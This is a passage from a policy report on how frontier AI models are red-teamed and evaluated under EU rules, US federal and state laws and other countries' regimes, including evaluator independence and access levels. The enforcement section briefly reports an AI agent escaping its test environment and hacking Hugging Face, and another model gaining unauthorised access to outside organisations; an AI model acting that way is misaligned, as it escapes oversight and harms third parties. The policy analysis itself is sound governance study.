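Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's chapter says that members of a testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. This expertise can be shown by a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal computations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. It also needs enough computing power, and engineers who can fix software bugs that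 make the model look less capable than it is.

The team must have enough time to design, run and analyse its tests competently. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, but does not require it, so a developer that allowed only a week would not automatically break the Code. The developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to describe the resources it gave the team, and the Office could ask why a week was enough.

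Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, with adequate access, information and time. They must be independent of the developer in funding, management and operations, and free to reach their own conclusions. A developer can go without them if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it has searched properly and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

Independence may be hard to judge in a small field, where a few developers could provide much of an evaluator's income. The AI Office is working on a system to score evaluators on their independence and qualifications. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested clarifying, among other things, how to score financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*,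 from October 2026, says the Office's current views may change.

### The release decision and the report

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

The developer writes its own criteria for this decision. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why using those levels keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as the tests missing some of the model's abilities or someone later getting around the safeguards. Companies had already promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, and the Code adds a duty to justify them to a regulator.

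The developer puts the justification in a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, which foreseeable conditions would change that judgment, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and a description of how testers obtained them. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have brought out the model's full ability.

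For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from picking only flattering examples, but five samples are too few to show reliably how often an attack works. If 5% of attempts succeeded, there would be about a 77% chance (0.95^5) that five random samples included no successes. The samples are more useful for seeing what a test was like and whether the grading was sensible. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any exchange that materially affected its understanding of a risk.

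Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show that one of the two exceptions applied.

The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A developer must send it the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for release, which need not include the detailed test results. The Office might therefore see adversarial test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. The public may see only a summary, which the developer must publish "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

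### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's chapter extends outside testing to models already on the market. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the evaluators must be able to read that reasoning. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it may not train its models on the evaluators' work without their permission.

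The same measure contains a form of safe harbour. A signatory promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings, for example by suing them or closing their accounts. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, mishandle users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The promise applies to the independent evaluators covered by the measure, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account may not be able to rely on it.

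### An example: a slightly stronger model

Suppose a signatory already sells a model that has been through the full assessment, and now wants to release a slightly stronger one. The scores below are invented.

| Benchmark | Old model | New model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 71% | The developer may disregard the increase if it does not materially raise the risk |
| Virology | 48% | 48% | The developer may be able to skip outside testing for biological risk |
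| Hacking tasks | 35% | 52% | The developer needs an outside evaluator for cyber risk |

The developer must first show that the old model can serve as a "safe reference model". The AI Office must have the old model's Model Report, unless the model was on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

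The developer then compares the two models for each risk. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, and if the model scores no higher than the other on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. The Code lets the developer disregard minor gains that make no material difference to the risk, so a slightly stronger model can still qualify.

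With these scores, the developer could skip outside testing for biological risk if the remaining conditions held. The jump in hacking ability would rule out this exception for cyber risk. The developer would still have to assess both risks itself, but could reuse earlier work that was still valid.

Under the exception, the developer would also not have to give outside evaluators access after release for biological risk. If the new model qualified for the exception for every risk, the developer would not have to publish a summary of its Model Report either. A single comparison by the developer can therefore remove several outside checks. The developer must justify the comparison in the Model Report, but the AI Office may not see the justification until release.

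Small upgrades could also add up to a large change, because the conditions compare each model only with its own reference, and a new model that has been through the full process can become the reference for the next one. The developer must allow for uncertainty and for any other sign that the risk has grown, but the Code doesn't require new outside testing after a set number of upgrades. If a reference model later proves unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped.

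A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator for the hacking tests may still release the model if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it allows another 20 business days for the tests, it should start looking at least eight weeks before the planned release. Evaluators who need confidential information count as qualified only once they have agreed to protect it, so a dispute over secrecy could also leave the developer without a qualified evaluator.

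The developer must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the cyber risk is acceptable, and must explain the failed search in its Model Report. The developer might respond by limiting the model's access to hacking tools. The Code also leaves the developer to decide how much the missing test should count.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The Code's drafters gave two of these models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, as examples of models with systemic risk.

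The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, can give the Commission's own testers much deeper access than the Code guarantees to outside evaluators. They may get everything the developer's employees can use and more, including the source code and the model's parameters. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious harm and the Commission has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Neither the earlier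 pledges nor Biden's order gave any authority that power.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, with formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The Office's staff is also small for the task. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counted 40 people working on AI safety, while the Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

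Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described what the requests covered in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and a fine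 if it ignores that one.

Further requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result.

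Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act obliges developers to test dangerous models but may not cover the harm a model does during a test. The Code calls for signatories to manage risks during development and to isolate models in sandboxes, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope.

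Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They say the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results. The Commission already has the legal power to test the models itself.

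## What American law and other countries require

No federal statute requires American developers to test an AI model before releasing it. The Trump administration relies on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it also used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety policies. Illinois also requires them to hire an auditor, but none of the three states requires developers to red-team their own models. Other countries' approaches range from Japan's advice on how to run a red-teaming exercise to a Chinese standard with a pass mark.

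### Government testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

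The agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", but they bind only the companies that sign them. According to NIST, they support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer decides for itself how to respond to a bad result.

CAISI's access is good by the standards of the earlier pledges. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, as the British government had recommended in 2023, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, which matters for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But the announcement gives no figure for how often CAISI has also attacked a finished product with its safeguards in place. Staffing may limit the work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting of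 frontier models, reports that observers across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second route, which the security agencies control. The administration had postponed the signing, planned for 21 May, because of worries about American competitiveness, and it cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

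The order told agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. These might include power grid operators and banks, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do.

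The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no date for the general launch, so the public may wait longer. For example, a developer that planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October could give it to the government on 1 September. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a single day and still be within the order's terms.

Unlike Biden's order, this one does not mention red teaming or adversarial testing. A cyber benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, not how easily a stranger could get the model to hack for them. Government testers could try to break the safeguards during the 30 days, but the order does not direct them to. Biological weapons, which Biden's order covered, are not a factor in which models this order covers.

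The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes a social media post in which the White House added: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The clause prevents officials from basing a licensing system on that section, but it leaves in place the powers the government already has under other laws, such as those on exports.

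Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expected companies to feel some pressure to join. They noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that companies that did might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

### How the government has used the order

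The government soon put pressure on AI companies through more than contracts. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

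The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects to the lack of rules, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

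These events show that the American government can delay a frontier model without a licensing law, which is a real change from 2023. Two interventions within a month are weaker evidence of a settled system. It is plausible that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, but that is an inference. The public also does not know which test results, if any, lay behind the decisions, so it is unclear how much red teaming
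 influenced them, if at all.

The framework is secret. The order gave agencies 60 days to design it, and in early August the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a subsequent lawsuit against federal agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to release the text in a coalition letter of 9 September. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

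The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If it published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and criminals might learn from them. It is less clear why the procedure has to be secret, including how long a review may last and whether a company can challenge the outcome.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related problem that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges models against it. If the benchmark is flawed, nobody outside the agencies can tell. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while officials keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, although several already work for the agencies whose judgment they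 would check. In a PBS interview, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supported the order as a voluntary measure but worried about how vaguely it describes the NSA's choice of models.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

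SB 53 does not require red teaming. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must also publish model reports that summarise the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. They must send the state regular summaries of their internal assessments too. A developer must therefore disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it can comply without involving any.

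A developer can still create a duty for itself, because it must follow the framework it publishes. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will attack each major model for two weeks before release. If the company gives them only three days, it breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor whose framework mentions only benchmarks can release its model without any such attack and without breaking a promise. The first company could also drop the two-week promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives careful companies some reason to promise less than they intend to do.

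*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the limits of this approach. It states that its purpose is "to create more transparency" and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, as a way of learning what to regulate. They argue that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may entrench the wrong practice, while waiting leaves the public unprotected. Under SB 53, companies design their own methods and disclose the evidence, and the state develops the ability to check it.

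So far the trust is easier to see than the verification. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they list the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices that will shape the law for years. That detail matters for red teaming because officials can check little unless a framework states who attacks the model and for how long. The report's contributors know both government and industry well. Since finishing their work on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

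Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York followed it closely. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act dropped that ban.

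The amending bill, printed in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it. Its statement of purpose repeats California's almost word for word. The new article covers transparency and reporting, and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Like SB 53, it leaves the choice of test to the company. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a delay that gives developers more time to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

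Other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have considered similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. Congress could interrupt this trend with bipartisan draft legislation from June 2026, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, would set federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws.

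### Outside audits in Illinois and at the White House

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction requires, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The audit must take place every year, as Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* notes. The GW centre says the laws of California, New York and Illinois share definitions and core duties and seem to be deliberately coordinated.

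To check whether the company in the earlier example kept its promise to give outside experts two weeks to attack its model, an auditor would look at contracts, access logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor would not need to test the model. The company would pass if the experts had their two weeks and the right managers read their report, even if the experts had tested only in English and missed a jailbreak that works in Hindi.

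A red team, by contrast, might find the Hindi jailbreak in a day, but it would not learn that managers had ignored the same finding a year earlier or left it out of the published summary. The audit is therefore useful for checking what the company does after a test. It cannot make up for a poor test unless the company's own policy sets a testing standard that the auditor can hold the company to.

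The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argues that, without a trusted evaluation framework, the Illinois audits will be inconsistent and perhaps meaningless. The objection would be strong if auditors had to certify that a model is safe, because the field has no agreed test for that. It is weaker against an audit of compliance, since a court or an auditor can often tell whether a company kept a specific promise. But if the promises are vague, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. The group would prefer national rules, and quotes Daniel Didech, the bill's lead sponsor in the Illinois House, as agreeing that this is a job for the federal government.

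The White House has since asked for audits too, but they are voluntary. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, outside assessment, and a committee of independent board members to review progress. Trump described the commitment as "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement.

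The commitment had no dates until December. The six companies (with xAI now listed under its parent, SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls and aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

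Some members of Congress want to require audits nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and its full title includes the words "independent evaluation". Brookings proposes going further and requiring a government licence for every frontier model, based on audits by approved agencies against standards from a neutral body such as NIST. That plan depends on standards that NIST has not yet written.

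### Red teaming as a legal defence

Texas and Colorado took a different approach, in which a company can gain protection in court by looking for faults in its own system. Without that protection, testing can be legally risky. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications and hires testers, who submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. They find that the system turns down older people more often. Their report could help the bank repair the system, but it could also be the best evidence against the bank in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise the bank not to test.

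Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, gave companies a reason to look for discrimination by their AI systems in important decisions such as loans, jobs and housing. A bank sued by the state attorney general, for example, would have a defence if it had discovered and cured the violation through red teaming or adversarial testing, feedback it had encouraged from users, or an internal review. The bank also had to be following a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's.

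The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, xAI challenged it in court, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, as Pillsbury reported. The clause is therefore better treated as a model for other legislatures than as a rule with a record of results.

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or HB 149, has been in force since January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, and the Act gives adversarial testing and red-team testing as examples. Colorado's defence also required the defendant to fix the violation. The Texas defence does not, but the Act separately gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

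The Texas defence probably protects companies less than it appears to. Red teams mostly find faults that nobody intended, and an accidental fault usually does not break a law that requires intent. Even without the defence, the bank in the example would have little to fear from HB 149 unless it had set out to exclude older applicants. Colorado's Act did not require intent, so its defence offered more to a company trying to find its own mistakes.

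Colorado relied on NIST's unsettled use of the term "red teaming", so a company might claim the defence after a very light exercise. But the company must have found the fault, and it is less likely to find one through a token exercise, so this kind of clause is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a simple duty to "conduct red teaming". The clause applies only to faults that the law already punishes, and neither state made it unlawful to release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

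### Japan, Singapore, China, Britain and Australia

Japan has the most detailed official advice, though companies don't have to follow it. Its AI Safety Institute published a *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The guide divides a red-teaming exercise into 15 steps, from assembling a team to following up on the fixes. It covers both the language model and the system built around it, and recommends testing before release and at intervals afterwards.

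Singapore's government organises tests instead. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming challenge in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. Anthropic's 2022 exercise had used only American crowdworkers. In 2025 the authority and its AI Verify Foundation matched 16 specialist testing companies with 17 organisations that used AI. Such programmes increase the supply of testers and show what testing a real product involves, but participation is voluntary, so companies with the most to hide are unlikely to take part.

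China makes testing compulsory and sets numerical pass marks. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that has since become a national standard, explains how to test the service. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a third set that it should answer.

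A developer can make a model look safe by having it refuse almost everything. The third set deals with this problem, which American and European rules mostly ignore. But these sets are benchmarks, and the company writes the questions itself, so it can train the model on similar ones. A model could also give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Keyword filters may catch many of those answers when they involve political content, but a 10% failure rate would be far too high for instructions on making a weapon, since an attacker needs only one usable answer.

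The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models before release, but no statute obliges developers to cooperate. Levi and colleagues judged the British government's role to be more institutionalised than the American one, and called the American approach comparatively light. That fairly describes the June order, but the export controls on Anthropic's models were a much heavier intervention than anything the British arrangement provides for.

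In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, one of which would have required organisations to test their models and systems and to monitor them after release. It has not enacted them, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws instead.

### Who must test, who checks and what follows

| Rule | Who must test | Who checks | What follows a bad result |
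|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Nobody; developers offer their models | CAISI, with other agencies | Improvements at the developer's choice |
| US order of June 2026 | Nobody; developers may offer their models | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Not stated |
| White House commitment, September 2026 | Six companies, by promise | An external auditor and a board committee | No enforcement |
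| California's SB 53 | Large developers, as their own frameworks provide | The state receives summaries; the attorney general can sue | The developer follows its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, as their own protocols provide | The state | The developer follows its own protocol |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, as their own policies provide | An independent auditor, every year | The developer follows its own policy |
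| Texas's HB 149 | Nobody | The attorney general | Finding a violation by testing protects the company |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Nobody has to red team | The attorney general | Finding and curing a violation gives the company a defence |
| Japan's guide | Nobody | The company itself | The company plans improvements |
| Singapore's programmes | Nobody; participants volunteer | Invited testers | The participant decides |
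| China's standard | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | The Cyberspace Administration | The service cannot complete its registration |
| Britain's testing | Nobody; developers cooperate | UK AISI | The developer decides |
| Australia's 2024 proposal | Organisations developing or using high-risk AI | Undecided | Undecided |

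## Who does the testing, and with what access and protection

Developers choose nearly everyone who tests a frontier model before its release. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to look for independent evaluators, but the developer still selects them and negotiates the contract. A developer can therefore influence the result without interfering in the test itself, for instance by picking a lenient tester or allowing too little time.

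| Tester | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they may publish | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | The developer | What the developer approves | Only if the developer's own rules let them |
| Paid contractor | The developer | The developer | What the contract allows | No |
| Invited non-profit | The developer, though the non-profit can decline | Donors, the developer or both | Usually a report that the developer has reviewed | No |
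| Government institute | The developer and the government, by agreement | Taxpayers | What the agreement allows | Not under the voluntary agreements |
| Uninvited researcher | Nobody | A university, a grant or the researcher | Anything, at some legal risk | No, because the model is already public |

In-house teams know the model best. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developer's computing budget, staff and specialised tools. The obvious weakness of in-house testing is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

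The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts part of this criticism. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outsiders can confirm a developer's safety claims, supply missing expertise and add independence of method, "where appropriate". In this description, outsiders review work the developer has already done. An outsider who is only allowed to check the developer's claims is less likely to find a danger the developer never considered.

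Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred specialists do this work full time, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do without supervision, has 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20.

### Who pays and who may publish

METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. A tester who depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. So does one who refuses payment, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. This argument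 is based on incentives, and because the contracts are confidential, it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone had softened a report.

The contracts also affect what the public learns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing of eight developers' 2025 models, relying partly on the companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI let testers of GPT-5 publish freely about tests they ran on the released model, but they needed its approval to publish pre-release results. It also had the final say on which parts of their reports went into the system card. Google DeepMind took its testers' raw data and wrote the report itself, without naming the testers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released. The institute found no mention of outside testers for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's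 R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The list of outside testers for GPT-5 included Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, so outside testers are not always independent of the developer.

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common terms. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, control their own analysis, describe their methods and results openly, and protect sensitive information.

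SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model without safeguards, and says in its report if its access was too limited to support a judgment. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot have a finding removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

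Under its own rules, SecureBio keeps one set of test tasks secret from everyone and gives developers only overall scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator can enforce them only by refusing the work, and a developer that dislikes them can look for a less strict evaluator.

A different way of paying evaluators might help more. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Evaluators would not depend on a single client, but the industry would still be paying, so their independence would depend largely on who awarded the grants. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, or through a pool run by a regulator. They recommend none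 of these alternatives yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Access to the model, to information and for long enough

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides a tester's access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the tester has.

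A tester with "black-box" access can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes before answering. This access can include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. "Grey-box" access also lets the tester see part of the model's workings and train it further on their own data. "White-box" access lets the tester see and change all the model's internal calculations.

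The information can be as basic as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to its model. It can also include the contents of the training data, the developer's own test results and the settings of its safety filters. Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, with written reasoning, a helpful-only version and filters that the tester can switch off | Further training, the probabilities of the model's words and the responses of its filters | All internal calculations, and direct access to the filters |
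| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods behind the internal tests, and the settings used in the product | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
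| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large gain in ability | A very large gain, or a release that depends on the result |

They believe that the EU's Code requires at least Level 1 and that developers could already offer Level 2. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

One part of the offer, however generous, may be of little use without the others. A tester who receives hundreds of pages of internal reports and has less than a week to finish will not get much from them. But deeper access to the model can partly make up for a lack of time, because a tester who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples to get a precise result.

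### What a model's internals can reveal

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000), but a product with millions of users might produce it every day. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can supply the text of the answer and calculate how likely the model is to write it. The calculation covers only the wording the tester supplies, and the same dangerous advice could be worded in many other ways.

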